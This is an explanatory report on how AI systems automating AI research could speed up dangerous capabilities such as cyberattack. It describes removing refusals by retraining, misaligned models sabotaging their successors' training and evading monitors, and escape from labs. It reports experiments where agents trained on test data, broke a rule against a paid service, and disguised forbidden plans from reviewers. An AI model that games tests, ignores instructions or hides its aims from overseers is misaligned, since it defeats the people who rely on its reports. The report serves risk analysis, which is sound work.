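# Automated AI research and recursive self-improvement as an amplifier of dangerous AI capabilities

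## What is recursive self-improvement, and why is it listed among dangerous capabilities?

Recursive self-improvement is a process in which AI systems help build better AI systems, which then help build still better ones. People may stay involved throughout. For decades people speculated about it as something for the far future, but an early form is now ordinary work at the frontier labs, the companies that train the most capable general AI models, such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. Staff there hand most of their coding, and a growing part of their experimental work, to models they have already built.

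Many experts inside and outside AI labs count skill at AI research as a dangerous capability, meaning an ability that could cause or enable large-scale harm. Other examples are autonomous cyberattack, help with biological or chemical weapons, mass persuasion, and evading human control. Unlike these, a better training algorithm hurts nobody by itself, but they worry that skill at AI research will bring the other capabilities sooner, in more fields, or to more actors.

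### How labs make a frontier model

A large language model, the kind of system behind ChatGPT and Claude, is a neural network, which is a very long calculation containing billions of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers set these weights through training rather than by hand.

In pretraining, the first stage, engineers gather and filter an enormous body of text and code. The network predicts each successive fragment of this text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights to make the correct fragment slightly more likely. After trillions of fragments, the network can plausibly continue almost any text, which requires considerable factual knowledge and reasoning as well as grammar.

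Then the lab applies reinforcement learning. The model makes many attempts at a task, a grader scores each one, and training adjusts the weights to make high-scoring attempts more likely. This works best on tasks that a program can grade quickly, such as writing code that must pass tests. Chan, Winter and colleagues (2026), in *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?*, trace recent progress in mathematics and coding to this sort of feedback. A lab can also keep improving the same model this way instead of starting a new full training run, which can take three months or more.

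Throughout this process, staff test the model on benchmarks, which are standard sets of problems with known answers, and check it for dangerous abilities and unintended behaviour.

Beyond these steps, a lab must decide what to train, including which data to keep, what the grader should reward, and whether a trick that worked on a small model will still work on one a hundred times the size. Staff make these decisions by running experiments, most of them far smaller than the final run, and arguing about the results. *When AI Builds AI* (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), a report on an expert workshop held by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, divides this work between research scientists and research engineers. Scientists come up with hypotheses, design experiments, interpret surprising results and decide which projects get computing power. Engineers write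 the code for an experiment, keep it from crashing, fix bugs and assemble datasets. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026) makes much the same distinction, and places the remaining human advantage in the scientists' work of choosing goals and judging which results to trust.

Automated AI research means AI systems proposing ideas, writing code, running experiments and judging results. It can also include designing better chips. Chan and colleagues concentrate on software because a lab can use an improved model for further research almost at once, while new chips and data centres take years.

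### Heavy use, a mostly automated lab, and a program that rewrites itself

People use "AI that improves itself" for situations that have little in common.

In a lab that uses AI heavily, a researcher decides what to try, asks a model to write the code, and reads the result. Toner and colleagues report that some observers consider this about as significant as the move from paper to spreadsheets.

In a lab whose AI does most of the work, agents (models that can run code and use tools for hours unattended) design and carry out experiments, while people choose the directions and approve the costly or risky steps. Anthropic thinks it is probably heading towards this arrangement. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (Pistillo, Mengesha and colleagues, 2026), from the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, describes a scale of six automation levels, from no AI involvement to full autonomy, and three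 separate questions about any lab: who does the work, who reviews it, and who decides. Pistillo and colleagues judge that the labs are close to handing over the work, are rapidly handing over review, and have gone least far in handing over decisions. Separating the questions is useful because a high level of automation in one area is little evidence of a high level in the others. For example, a model can lead a project under loose supervision without having the authority to approve a release.

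A frontier model's abilities are in its weights, not in readable source code that it could open and edit, so the picture many newcomers have of a program rewriting itself fits it badly. To get a better model, an AI system would have to do roughly what the human staff do: prepare data, write training code, obtain computing power, launch a run and test the result. This would produce a successor or a further-trained copy. Each round takes time and hardware, which gives people chances to inspect the process or refuse to let it continue.

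Definitions of recursive self-improvement vary in breadth. *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* (Ord, 2026) uses the term for everything from humans doing almost all the work to AI doing all of it, and for systems that improve their own files as well as systems that build new ones. Anthropic reserves it for an AI system that designs and develops its own successor fully autonomously, and adds that "we are not there yet". People who agree on the facts about a lab can therefore disagree about whether recursive self-improvement has begun there. This report uses the broad definition because it is more useful for this topic, and uses "full recursive self-improvement" for the case where humans are no longer involved.

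Chan and colleagues define an intelligence explosion as an acceleration so large that advances which would otherwise take years arrive within months or less. In their account, better AI systems act as a larger and faster research workforce, which then builds even better systems. Recursive self-improvement can be weaker than this. Ord's definition explicitly includes loops that only multiply the speed of progress by some factor, and loops whose gains soon fizzle out.

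### From Good's machine to a list of dangerous capabilities

The statistician I. J. Good, a wartime colleague of Alan Turing, described the core of the idea in *Speculations on perceptrons and other automata* (Good, 1959). He wrote that people could use a good enough machine to design a better one, and that an "explosion" would follow, which might end in utopia or in the extermination of the human race.

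The widely quoted version came six years later. Good (1965), in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses any human, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Designing machines is an intellectual activity, so such a machine "could design even better machines", those machines could do the same, and human intelligence would fall far behind. The paper opens with the claim that human survival *depends* on building such a machine early, so it was more than a warning. Good added the condition that the machine be "docile enough" to tell people how to keep it under control. Gizmodo's account of the paper includes this condition, but many retellings drop it.

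Good's argument is sound enough up to the claim that the machine could design better machines. An intelligence explosion also requires each improvement to help with the next by enough to offset the growing difficulty of finding it. Good takes this for granted, but whether it holds has to be settled by mathematics and measurement. His starting assumption is also stronger than necessary. He assumes a machine that surpasses everyone at everything, but a system that was excellent at AI research and mediocre at the rest could start the same loop. Chalmers, in *The Singularity*, later restated the idea in terms of generations of machines, each creating more intelligent ones, which puts the emphasis on the sequence instead of on one extraordinary device.

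AI research became a capability to test for in 2023, when *Model evaluation for extreme risks* (Shevlane, Farquhar and colleagues, 2023) included AI development in a list of nine dangerous capabilities. The paper, by researchers at Google DeepMind, OpenAI, Anthropic and several universities, addresses harm on the scale of tens of thousands of lives or hundreds of billions of dollars. The other eight capabilities are cyber-offense, deception, persuasion, political strategy, weapons acquisition, long-horizon planning, situational awareness (a model's knowledge of what it is and whether someone is testing it) and self-proliferation (the ability to break out and run copies of itself elsewhere).

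That entry has three parts. The model could build new AI systems from scratch, including dangerous ones. It could adapt existing models to perform better on tasks relevant to extreme risks. Or, as an assistant, it could make people who are building dual-use AI capabilities (those with both civilian and harmful uses) significantly more productive. The third part sets a low bar, because a model can meet it without ever acting alone.

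The paper's own rule of thumb is also hard to apply to this entry. The rule treats a model as highly dangerous if its abilities would suffice for extreme harm, assuming that someone misuses it or that it pursues goals its makers did not intend. For cyberattack, a lab can test what the model is able to break into. With AI development, the harm may come through a different model that does not exist at the time of the test. A lab that finds no skill at cyberattack in its current model has learned little about the model that the current one will help to build. Shevlane and colleagues partly addressed this problem by asking labs to test weaker models before a large training run, to test at intervals during the run and again before release, and to delay or pause if the results were bad enough.

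### The amplifier claim in four premises

The argument for listing recursive self-improvement is that automated AI research is dangerous chiefly because it brings other dangerous capabilities sooner, in more fields, or to more actors. This argument, which we can call the amplifier claim, depends on four premises.

1. AI systems can do much of the work of AI research.
2. Their doing it speeds up AI progress.
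3. The faster progress reaches dangerous abilities.
4. It outruns the safeguards and defences that people would otherwise have had time to build.

Any of these can fail even if the ones before it hold. AI systems might write nearly all of a lab's code but speed up the lab only a little, because the slowest remaining step limits the overall pace (Amdahl's law). This has already happened at Anthropic, where human review became the bottleneck once Claude was producing much more code. Progress might also speed up mainly on checkable tasks, while practical laboratory skill, for example, stays about the same.

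The third and fourth premises hold to different degrees in different fields, so one conclusion is unlikely to fit both cyberattack and biology. Cyberattack is digital and easy to grade, so faster AI research should bring gains there early, but Chan and colleagues point out that cyber defence can also move at the speed of AI. Gains in biology are harder to achieve because experiments are slow and costly. Biological defences are slower still, because a virus spreads by copying itself, while people have to manufacture a vaccine and administer it person by person.

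Automated AI research could make dangerous capabilities harder to prepare for even without an intelligence explosion. As a hypothetical example, suppose a dangerous capability is two years away at today's pace, and software vendors, hospitals and regulators need eighteen months to prepare for it. If the pace of AI progress doubles once, without compounding, the capability arrives after one year, six months before they are ready. An explosion would make the shortfall far worse.

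METR, a non-profit that measures what AI systems can do, made a related criticism in its review of Anthropic's February risk report (METR, 2026). It said Anthropic's argument missed the possibility of a substantial acceleration before AI research is fully automated. A lab that watches only for full automation can miss the earlier period in which its exposure to risk is already growing.

Automated research could also lead to harm by a second route, the loss of human understanding and oversight. Toner and colleagues distinguish this from the effect of speed. Faster progress leaves people less time, while automation also leaves them with less understanding of how the lab produced its models. Pistillo and colleagues worry chiefly that a lab will unknowingly hand its research to a misaligned model, one that pursues goals its makers did not intend. Such a model could corrupt the training of its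 successors and sabotage the tests meant to catch them, and weaker human oversight would make this harder to notice. Pistillo and colleagues argue that these risks do not depend on an intelligence explosion. Both routes bear on the fourth premise, since human oversight is one of the safeguards.

### How to measure the pace, and where to draw a line

The second premise is about pace, so assessing it requires a measure of progress. Single benchmarks are poor measures because models reach the top scores within a year or two, after which the benchmark can't be used to distinguish between them. A capabilities index avoids this problem by combining many benchmarks into one score per model. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), published by the research organisation Epoch AI. It draws on 41 benchmarks, according to Epoch AI's *Overview*.

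Epoch AI's *Methodology* borrows its statistics from school testing, where examiners have long needed to compare pupils who sat different papers. Each model gets a capability, C. Each benchmark gets a difficulty, D, and a slope, α, which says how sharply scores rise as capability passes the difficulty. The expected score is then

expected score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

When capability equals difficulty, the formula gives a score of 50%. WeirdML and ARC-AGI have the same difficulty, 145.4, but their slopes are 0.08 and 0.21. A model with an index of 140 should score about 39% on WeirdML and 25% on ARC-AGI, while a model at 150 should score about 59% and 72%. ARC-AGI, the steeper test, separates models near its level well but is nearly useless for models far above or below it. Epoch's software estimates every C, D and α together from the whole table of scores. It can place the benchmarks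 on one scale because many models have taken several of the same tests. Epoch then fixes that scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet at 130 and GPT-5 at 150.

Since both anchors are a matter of choice, a score of 150 does not mean "15% more capable than 130". The forum essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ, where the step from 85 to 100 is not really the same increase in cleverness as the step from 115 to 130. This matters because any claim that progress has doubled in speed assumes that a point near the top of the scale is worth as much as a point near the bottom. Anthropic also keeps its own version of the index (AECI). According to *Epoch AI*, a reference page about the organisation of that name, AECI scores are not directly comparable with the public ones because only sparse data connect the two.

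*A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho et al., 2025), the paper behind the index, proposes using it to detect sudden accelerations of the kind that automated research might cause. The index could detect such an acceleration but could not identify its cause, since more staff, computing power or money would also accelerate progress. The amplifier claim concerns only the acceleration attributable to the use of AI, which no benchmark measures directly.

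A general index is also a poor measure of whether a model is dangerous in a given field. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, offers a workable test, under which a skill becomes a dangerous capability when it "materially weakens a constraint in a credible pathway to harm". It compares the point at which a harmful outcome becomes feasible for a particular actor to a gate, and the actor's money, expertise, materials and access to a ladder, to which AI adds rungs. A state laboratory may need much less help than a novice, so the same model can make the harm feasible for the laboratory but not for the novice.

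Labs turn this reasoning into capability thresholds, levels of ability at which a lab's own safety policy requires stronger safeguards. A threshold for cyberattacks or weapons can refer to a recognisable outcome. AI research has no such outcome of its own because its effect is to extend what everyone can do, so its threshold has to refer to something less tangible, such as how much AI has sped up progress.

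## How could a system that does AI research gain dangerous abilities it lacked?

The third premise of the amplifier claim is that faster progress reaches dangerous abilities, and there are at least five possible mechanisms for this. Two would make a model itself more capable. In targeted repair, an AI researcher finds a weakness in the model and trains it away, and in general gain, better training methods improve every ability at once. Lower cost would let more people afford to use an existing ability. Weaker safeguards would release an ability that a model already has but refuses to use. With inheritance, a misaligned system would pass its aims to the model it helps to build.

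### Targeted repair

Lab staff already do this when a model is bad at something they want it to do well.

1. Run the model on a test, collect the tasks it fails and work out why.
2. Write many practice tasks that need the missing skill, none of them taken from the test.
3. Build a grader that can tell a good attempt from a bad one.
4. Train the model on the practice tasks.
5. Test it again on tasks it has not seen, and start over with whatever it still fails.

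A system that could do all five steps could also do them for a dangerous skill, if someone or the system itself can build the grader.

In a hypothetical example, a model fails 70% of the tasks on a test, and each round of practice halves its failure rate. The rate falls to 35%, then 17.5%, then 8.75%, so after three rounds the model succeeds on about 91% of the tasks.

A poor grader might catch only 42 of the 70 failures in every hundred tasks and pass the other 28 as correct. Each round of training halves only the failures that the grader catches, so these fall to 21, then 10.5, then 5.25. After three rounds, the model's success rate is about 95% by the grader's count, but its true rate is about 67% and can never exceed 72%, however long the loop runs. The reality would probably be worse, because training favours whatever scores well, including wrong answers that the grader passes.

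*PostTrainBench* (Rank, Bhatnagar and colleagues, 2026) measured how well agents can do post-training, which is everything a lab does to a model after pretraining, unaided. Each agent received a small base model (one with no post-training), a target benchmark, one graphics processor and ten hours, but no starter code or training data. The study used four base models and seven benchmarks, which covered mathematics, science, coding, health advice, creative writing and function calling (writing a correctly formatted request to another program).

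In one run, Claude Opus 4.5 had to improve Google's Gemma-3-4B model at short programming problems. The base model solved none of the first twenty. The agent searched the web for training data, wrote a training script with a filter to keep test problems out, and began training on about 203,000 examples. That attempt ran out of time after nearly six hours, with 38% of the training done. The agent cut the data to 20,000 examples and found a missing configuration file, and the model scored 28.7%. A final attempt with 30,000 examples reached 37.3%. The run took nine hours and twenty minutes and cost $4.62 in model charges.

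Across all models and benchmarks, the base models averaged 7.5%. The best agent, which used Claude Opus 4.6, raised this to 23.2%, while the developers' own post-trained versions scored 51.1%. The 23.2% overstates what the agent achieved, since the base models scored 18.1% without further training when the prompt included a few worked examples. Much of the improvement therefore probably came from learning to answer in the format the test required. Function calling, which is largely a matter of format, rose from 1.5% to 75.9%. Competition mathematics rose only from 1.7% to 5.0%, and graduate-level science ended at about 25%, the score expected from guessing.

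How quickly an agent could give a model a dangerous skill depends a lot on why the model fails. If the model fails at a cyberattack because it formats its commands wrongly, an agent could plausibly fix that within a day, but these results give much less reason to expect a quick fix if the model can't find the flaw in the target system.

Newer agents do better at post-training. On one of the four base models, *TrainExplorer* (2026) reports an average of 27.5% for an agent using GPT-5.5 and 36.5% for one using GPT-5.6 Sol, against 44.8% for the developer's own version. In competition mathematics, the GPT-5.6 Sol agent got the model to 15%, well short of the developer's 26.7%. Developers are also starting to train models for this skill directly. *Training LLM Agents to Automate LLM Post-Training with RSI-Dojo* (2026) describes a system that produces many post-training tasks, so that a model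 that is weak at post-training can learn from recorded attempts at them.

AI agents have already outperformed a model's developers at training it for narrow tasks. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained Gemma-3-4B to score 89% on function calling, while Google's own version scored 67%. This is poor evidence that the agent is the better engineer, because Google was making a general-purpose model and the agent only had to improve one skill. But someone trying to give a model a particular dangerous skill would also only have to improve that skill.

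The agents often cheated, which is an example of the poor-grader problem. GPT-5.1 Codex Max trained three of the four base models on the function-calling test questions, which the dataset's publishers had confusingly filed under "train". MiniMax M2.5 copied 448 science questions from the test and repeated them ten times. Claude Opus 4.6, the best agent overall, had the most flags, with 12 in 84 runs. A judge model gave flagged runs the untrained model's score, so the 89% should come from a clean run, although Rank and colleagues acknowledge that the judge may have missed some cases. Training on the test produces a high score without the skill, so an agent that does this is a bad tool for anyone who wants the skill or for a lab that wants to know what its models can do.

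### The same operation with a benign target

In August 2026, researchers at Anthropic and UC Berkeley used targeted repair on a larger scale, with safety as the goal. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (Chen, Wen and Kirchner, 2026) covers ten alignment failures, including deception, sycophancy (giving in to a user's mistaken belief) and compliance with jailbreaks (prompts that trick a model into helping with something harmful). An earlier paper, *A3* (Zhang, Sleight and Benton, 2026), describes an agent that reduced several such failures with little human help.

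For each failure, five agents running Claude Opus 4.8 worked in parallel for up to 48 hours. Each agent read a survey of earlier research, chose a method and wrote it up as a short paper before it had any results. A monitoring model then read the agent's code and rejected any method that used test data or copied the behaviour of a stronger model. If the code passed, the agent trained a small open model for about half an hour on one processor. A separate program scored the result and posted it where all five agents could see it, and the next attempt began.

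The researchers took great care over the grader. Each failure had three to five benchmarks, and the score on each was the share of the possible improvement that the method achieved:

share closed = (score − baseline) / (1 − baseline)

Going from 30% to 91.25%, as in the invented example, closes 87.5% of the gap. The agents had to raise the geometric mean of these shares, which is zero if any share is zero, so a method that greatly improved results on two benchmarks but not at all on a third scored zero. One further benchmark, which the agents never learned of, tested whether the improvement was real. These precautions mattered because the agents' gains did not generalise when they worked against only one benchmark.

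The agents found methods that worked for all ten failures. According to Anthropic, the methods closed between 26% and 96% of the gap. The gains held up on the hidden benchmarks and on models up to 4.7 times larger.

Twenty-eight experienced safety researchers, with up to eight hours each, also proposed methods for seven of the failures. The agents overtook the best human idea after 6.4 hours on average, and giving them a human idea to start from made no difference. The people couldn't revise their ideas, while the agents' result was the best of roughly 150 attempts, so Chen and colleagues rightly decline to treat this as a direct comparison. The setup is still realistic for how a lab would use such agents. An agent costs about $4 an hour and a human researcher in this study cost $150, so a lab could afford 150 attempts by agents but not by people.

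Agents could run the same procedure with benchmarks that measured skill at breaking into networks, but it is less clear whether they would succeed. A sycophantic model often knows the right answer, so training only has to change which answer it gives. About three-quarters of the methods trained the model partly on its own outputs, which works if the model already produces good behaviour some of the time. If a model lacks a skill altogether, the agents may have nothing to build on. The study is therefore strong evidence that agents can run the repair loop, but weaker evidence that the loop can add an ability the model lacks.

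### General gain

A model can gain dangerous abilities through general improvement, without anyone intending it. For example, an AI system doing research might find a better way to filter training data or a more efficient learning algorithm. The lab confirms on small models that the method works, then uses it to train its next general model. That model is better at most of what its training covers, and it may also have dangerous abilities that safety testers find only after it is trained.

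A system can gain dangerous skills this way because they are often similar to skills that developers want. *Automating AI Research Poses Novel Risks* (Lermen, 2026) gives the example of Anthropic's Mythos model, which is strong at both attacking and defending computer systems. It is less certain how much general gains improve a system's skills in fields such as biology.

Forethought's research note *How Can AI Labs Incorporate Risks From AI Accelerating AI Progress* (2025) shows how large the effect could be. Suppose the computing power needed to train a model of a given ability halves every year. If AI tripled that pace, the requirement would halve every four months, making training eight times as efficient within a year. The note compares this to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 in one year without extra training compute, except that the lab would be starting from a model that was already very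 capable.

AlphaEvolve, a 2025 system from Google DeepMind, gives some idea of how AI can improve the tools used to develop AI. It improves computer programs by a process similar to natural selection. *Mathematical exploration and discovery at scale* (2025) explains that the system keeps a population of programs, uses a language model to alter some of the better ones, and scores the results with an evaluator. The best programs survive to the next round. *Towards Scientific Intelligence* (2025) lists uses including data-centre scheduling, circuit design and the matrix multiplication routines that take up most of a neural network's computing time. Faster routines make every training run cheaper, whatever the model is for.

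AlphaEvolve works only where someone can supply an evaluator, and doing so can be most of the work. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) describes subject experts who spent many months discovering constraints they had failed to state and adjusting the scoring until the system produced valid solutions. People still did the scientists' work of deciding what to look for and what would count as finding it.

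The other system is closer to the popular picture of a program that rewrites itself. The Gödel machine, an older theoretical design, would change its own code only after proving that the change was an improvement. Such proofs are impossible in practice, so Zhang, Hu and colleagues (2025) replaced them with tests in *Darwin Gödel Machine*. Their system is a coding agent, made up of a language model and the surrounding code that supplies tools and organises the work. The agent edits only this surrounding code. In each round, the system selects an earlier version of the agent, favouring high scorers with few descendants. That version reads the logs of its own test attempts, proposes one new feature and writes it into its own code. The system archives any new version that can still edit code, even if it scores worse than its parent, because a poor version sometimes leads to a good one later.

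After 80 rounds, the agent's success rate had risen from 20% to 50% on SWE-bench, a set of real repair jobs in open-source software, and from 14.2% to 30.7% on Polyglot, a coding test in several languages. The new features were sensible and fairly ordinary, such as viewing part of a file instead of all of it, or making several attempts and choosing the best.

When the researchers had the original agent do all the editing, the gains tapered off quickly, which is decent evidence that the improved agents were also better at improving themselves. The evolved code also helped Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which had taken no part in its development, raising the model's score from 19% with the original code to 59.5%.

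However, the language model's weights never changed, and Zhang and colleagues leave retraining it to future work. The agent also could not change the rules for selecting and keeping versions. A later system, Hyperagents, can edit its own procedure for making modifications, according to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026). *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes another later system, the Huxley-Gödel Machine, which guides its search by how productive a version's whole line of descendants is.

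No experiment has demonstrated full recursive self-improvement, in which a system trains a more capable successor that then carries out the next round of research. In PostTrainBench and most of Chen and colleagues' study, strong agents trained much weaker models. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved the code around a fixed model, and AlphaEvolve improved programs that people had selected and knew how to score. None of these experiments aimed at a dangerous ability. Targeted repair doesn't require full recursive self-improvement, though, since a single pass could add a dangerous skill if the grader were good enough and the model were capable of learning the skill.

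### Lower cost

When only a few companies can afford to create an ability, governments know where to look for it. But when research reduces the computing power needed for that ability, its cost falls and more organisations can build or run it. Ord distinguishes gains in efficiency from gains in intelligence. Efficiency gains alone could spread a dangerous ability, even if the world's most capable model did not improve.

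Lermen cites an estimate that the computing power required for a given level of language-model performance halves roughly every eight months, with a plausible range of five to fourteen months. Suppose a model with some dangerous ability costs $100 million to train today. After two years, or three halvings, training an equally capable model would cost $12.5 million. If automated research tripled the pace, there would be nine halvings in those two years, and the cost would fall to just under $200,000, which a well-funded criminal group could afford.

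This calculation assumes that the new methods become public. A lab could keep them secret, and outsiders would then have to steal them. *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (Clymer, Duan and colleagues, 2025), which grew out of a two-day expert workshop, explains why theft would become more serious once models can do AI research. A stolen model normally stays at the same level and soon falls behind, but one that can do AI research could help the thieves build better models without recruiting experienced researchers. Forethought similarly worries that a state could steal a model's weights to speed up its own AI programme.

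Clymer and colleagues also consider a model that copies itself out of the lab, acquires money and computing power, and keeps improving. It might be fairly harmless when it escapes and become extremely dangerous only months or years later, so its abilities at the time of escape would be a poor guide to the eventual harm.

Either way, improving a model takes hardware. Clymer and colleagues define a threshold at which AI agents could reach catastrophic capabilities quickly, for example within a year, with the help of only a handful of people and less than 100 times the computing power that frontier developers use for training. The limit on computing power is surprisingly loose. Hardly any thief could get enough for even one frontier training run, so a system could cross this threshold and still not help most thieves reach those capabilities. Small repairs can take much less hardware. Renting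 the processor for one of Rank and colleagues' ten-hour runs costs about $30, although the models in those runs were tiny by frontier standards. A thief is therefore more likely to manage a cheap improvement to a stolen model than to build its successor.

The developer of an open model publishes its weights, so anyone can download them without stealing them. Open models generally lag behind the best closed ones, and this lag determines how long someone without money or hacking skill must wait for a given ability.

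Automated research could bring that date forward or leave it unchanged. Suppose, using invented figures, that a dangerous ability is 24 months away in closed models and 30 months away in open ones, a lag of six months. If automated research doubles the pace everywhere and the lag stays at six months, open models gain the ability after 18 months. If only the closed labs get faster, closed models gain it after 12 months and open models still take 30, so the lag grows to 18. Ord expects recursive self-improvement to widen the capability gap between a leader and a rival a few months behind, which fits the second case better. But open developers can also use AI agents for their research, and published efficiency gains help those with the least computing power.

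Clymer and colleagues point out that wider access could also strengthen defences against misuse and make power less concentrated. They still recommend caution about systems that could rapidly improve enough to cause an extreme catastrophe, until there is evidence that society could withstand the resulting attacks.

### Weaker safeguards

A model's refusals come from post-training, so more post-training can remove them. Someone who has the weights can train the model to comply, check whether it still refuses, and repeat until it doesn't. This training makes the model's existing knowledge of weapons or hacking available without adding to it, and that access may be all a potential attacker lacked.

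A skilled engineer can do this without an AI researcher. Automation would mainly reduce the expertise required, as it would for any other kind of post-training. Chen and colleagues' results are indirect evidence that it could, because half an hour of training on one processor was enough to change how small open models behaved. They only trained models to be safer, but there is no obvious reason why the same methods couldn't make models less safe.

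This applies mostly to open models and stolen ones. Customers of a closed model never hold its weights, and the company can watch for suspicious requests. But an employee with access to the weights could do it, and Clymer and colleagues include rogue employees among the people who might misuse a lab's internal agents.

Refusals also don't keep all of a closed model's knowledge from reaching other models. Lermen describes an experiment in which researchers trained open models on chemistry answers from a frontier model whose safeguards were working. Those answers contained enough related knowledge to make the open models more capable at dangerous chemistry as well.

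Some safeguards are only instructions, and these can stop working even when no one attacks them. Rank and colleagues told agents not to use a particular paid service to generate training data. About two and a half hours into one run, GPT-5.1 Codex Max noted the rule and chose another approach. About four and a half hours later, after repeated failures, it used the service, probably because the rule was no longer in the text the model could see.

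### Inheritance

Labs already use models to write training data, grade other models' answers and run tests. If one of those models were misaligned, each of these jobs would give it some influence over its successor. It could write training examples that favour its own aim, give good grades to answers that express it, and fail to report signs of it in tests. A successor that acquired the aim and took over the same jobs could pass it on to the next model. Ord worries that a single unaligned AI could corrupt all the later ones this way. Forethought adds that the threat begins well before AI speeds up progress by much, because a model needs only a part in the work to influence training.

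Clymer and colleagues describe several forms of this sabotage. A model could plant dangerous knowledge or goals in large volumes of synthetic training data. It could falsify the results of safety experiments, or insert bugs that delay the experiments. It could also use computing power meant for experiments to do its own research, such as finding unknown software flaws or ways around the lab's monitors. A successor model that inherited the results of that research could gain new abilities as well as unwanted aims.

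Something similar could happen unintentionally. If a self-improving system keeps any change that raises its benchmark score, and the benchmark doesn't measure some property people care about, a small flaw that raises the score will survive and may grow. Zhang and colleagues warn that this could amplify misalignment over successive generations. They found no harmful behaviour in their own agents, which ran in isolation and changed only their own code.

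The closest real example is a second experiment by Chen and colleagues, in which a weaker model trained a stronger one. Claude Sonnet 5 had to correct the ten alignment failures in an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, which had not yet received most of Anthropic's alignment training. Sonnet 5 tested more than 50 solutions in about 60 hours. The best one used only about 2,400 training examples and closed 65% of the safety gap, compared with 72% for the version of Opus 4.8 that Anthropic released.

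This is encouraging for alignment research, at least for failures that an automated audit can measure. It also shows a model writing the data that shapes a more capable model's conduct, which is what inheritance would require. If 2,400 good examples can do so much, a small number of bad ones might do real damage. However, a person can read 2,400 examples in a few days, but not the hundreds of thousands or more in a conventional alignment dataset.

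A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 attempts (2.4%) by agents in the main study. Most of the cheating agents resubmitted an unchanged model, hoping for a luckier score, but eight tried to disguise a forbidden plan from their reviewers. One reasoned that it could "defend it as a generic pressure pattern" if it varied the wording enough. None of the disguised plans reached the top three on its leaderboard. The agents apparently wanted a better score, and there is no sign that any of them wanted to influence later models. The monitor relied largely on reading the agents' reasoning, so it would work less well against a model that also hid its intentions there.

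A model that tried to pass on its aims would face a version of the labs' own alignment problem. It would have to instil a particular aim in a system more capable than itself, using methods that labs do not find reliable, and its successor would have to do the same for the next generation. This is a considerable obstacle to deliberate inheritance, but less of an obstacle to accidental inheritance, because no particular aim has to survive and any flaw that the tests miss could be passed on.

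## Do gains in AI research carry over to dangerous fields?

General gain means that better training methods improve every ability at once. The claim that automated AI research amplifies dangerous capabilities relies on this mechanism more than on the others because it doesn't require anyone to intend harm. General gain extends to dangerous fields only if progress in AI research makes models better at cyberattack, biology, persuasion and acting on their own, and not mainly at more AI research.

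People confuse two questions. The first is whether a model that is good at AI research will itself be good at, say, hacking, because both kinds of work need the same skills. The second, which the amplifier claim depends on, is whether better research methods make *later* models more capable in dangerous fields. A model could be a superb AI researcher and a poor virologist and still help build a successor that was good at both.

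The most direct test would be to train two models that differ only in whether AI improved their training methods, then compare their dangerous abilities. Most of the evidence is less direct and comes from comparing successive models to see which abilities changed together.

### Scores that rise together

A capabilities index gives each model a single score, which would work badly if progress in one field, such as mathematics, were unconnected to progress in another, such as coding. Zvi Mowshowitz writes in the newsletter post *Claude Mythos #3* that Anthropic's version of the index showed a remarkably clear trend line over time, until Claude Mythos Preview scored above it.

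The fact that models' scores in different subjects rise together is weaker evidence of carryover than it looks. Newer models usually get more computing power, more data and more practice in every subject their developers care about, so their scores would rise together even if work on one subject did nothing for the others.

Gains from AI research seem to appear in more than one kind of task. In *From AGI to ASI*, a Google DeepMind report, Genewein, Franklin and colleagues (2026) cite estimates that the computing power needed to match a 2012 image-recognition system has fallen about threefold a year, with similar or faster falls for language tasks. They attribute this mostly to many small improvements that add up. But images and text are both plentiful and digital, so even identical gains in both would be weak evidence about gains in laboratory skill.

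A sharp improvement in a dangerous skill that nobody had trained the model for would be more convincing evidence. Anthropic claims to have seen this.

### Cyberattack

In April 2026, Anthropic announced Mythos Preview, which it described as a general-purpose model that was strikingly good at computer security. *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview's cybersecurity capabilities* (Carlini, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) says that Anthropic "did not explicitly train" the model for these abilities, and that the abilities resulted from general improvements in code, reasoning and autonomy.

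In two tests, Mythos Preview was far better at exploiting software flaws than the earlier Claude Opus 4.6. In the first, models had to turn known flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits, which are programs that use a flaw to do something the software should not allow. Opus 4.6 succeeded twice in several hundred attempts, and Mythos Preview succeeded 181 times. In the second, Anthropic ran its models on about a thousand open-source projects and graded the worst crash they could cause on a five-level scale. Opus 4.6 reached the third level once and never got higher. Mythos Preview reached the fifth level, complete control of the program, on ten fully patched targets.

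I'd put some weight on Anthropic's explanation, but "explicitly" leaves a lot of room.

 

Much of the practice models get on automatically graded programming tasks is also useful for attacking software. Outsiders can't check Anthropic's account of its training. Mowshowitz points out that Mythos is a larger model than Opus, so some of the jump probably came from size rather than better methods.

Coding skill plausibly carries over to hacking, since fixing a flaw and exploiting it both begin with reading the code and working out where it breaks. Carlini and colleagues say the same improvements made the model better at both. According to Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026), OpenAI also found significant advances in both agentic coding and cybersecurity when it tested another model, Astra, before release.

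The two skills don't improve at the same rate, though. A month before the Mythos announcement, Anthropic wrote that Opus 4.6 was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overhyped* treats finding a flaw and developing an exploit as separate abilities, since an attacker needs both. Epoch AI gathered about fifteen cyber benchmarks to check Anthropic's claims and concluded that Mythos Preview was a major advance in exploit development. This supports the claim that the improvement was real, but not Anthropic's explanation of its cause.

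### The 32-step network attack

Most security tests pose one isolated problem, but a real intrusion requires many successful steps in a row. The UK's AI Security Institute, a government body that tests frontier models, therefore built a simulated company network in which a full takeover requires 32 steps, starting with reconnaissance. It estimates that the attack would take people about 20 hours.

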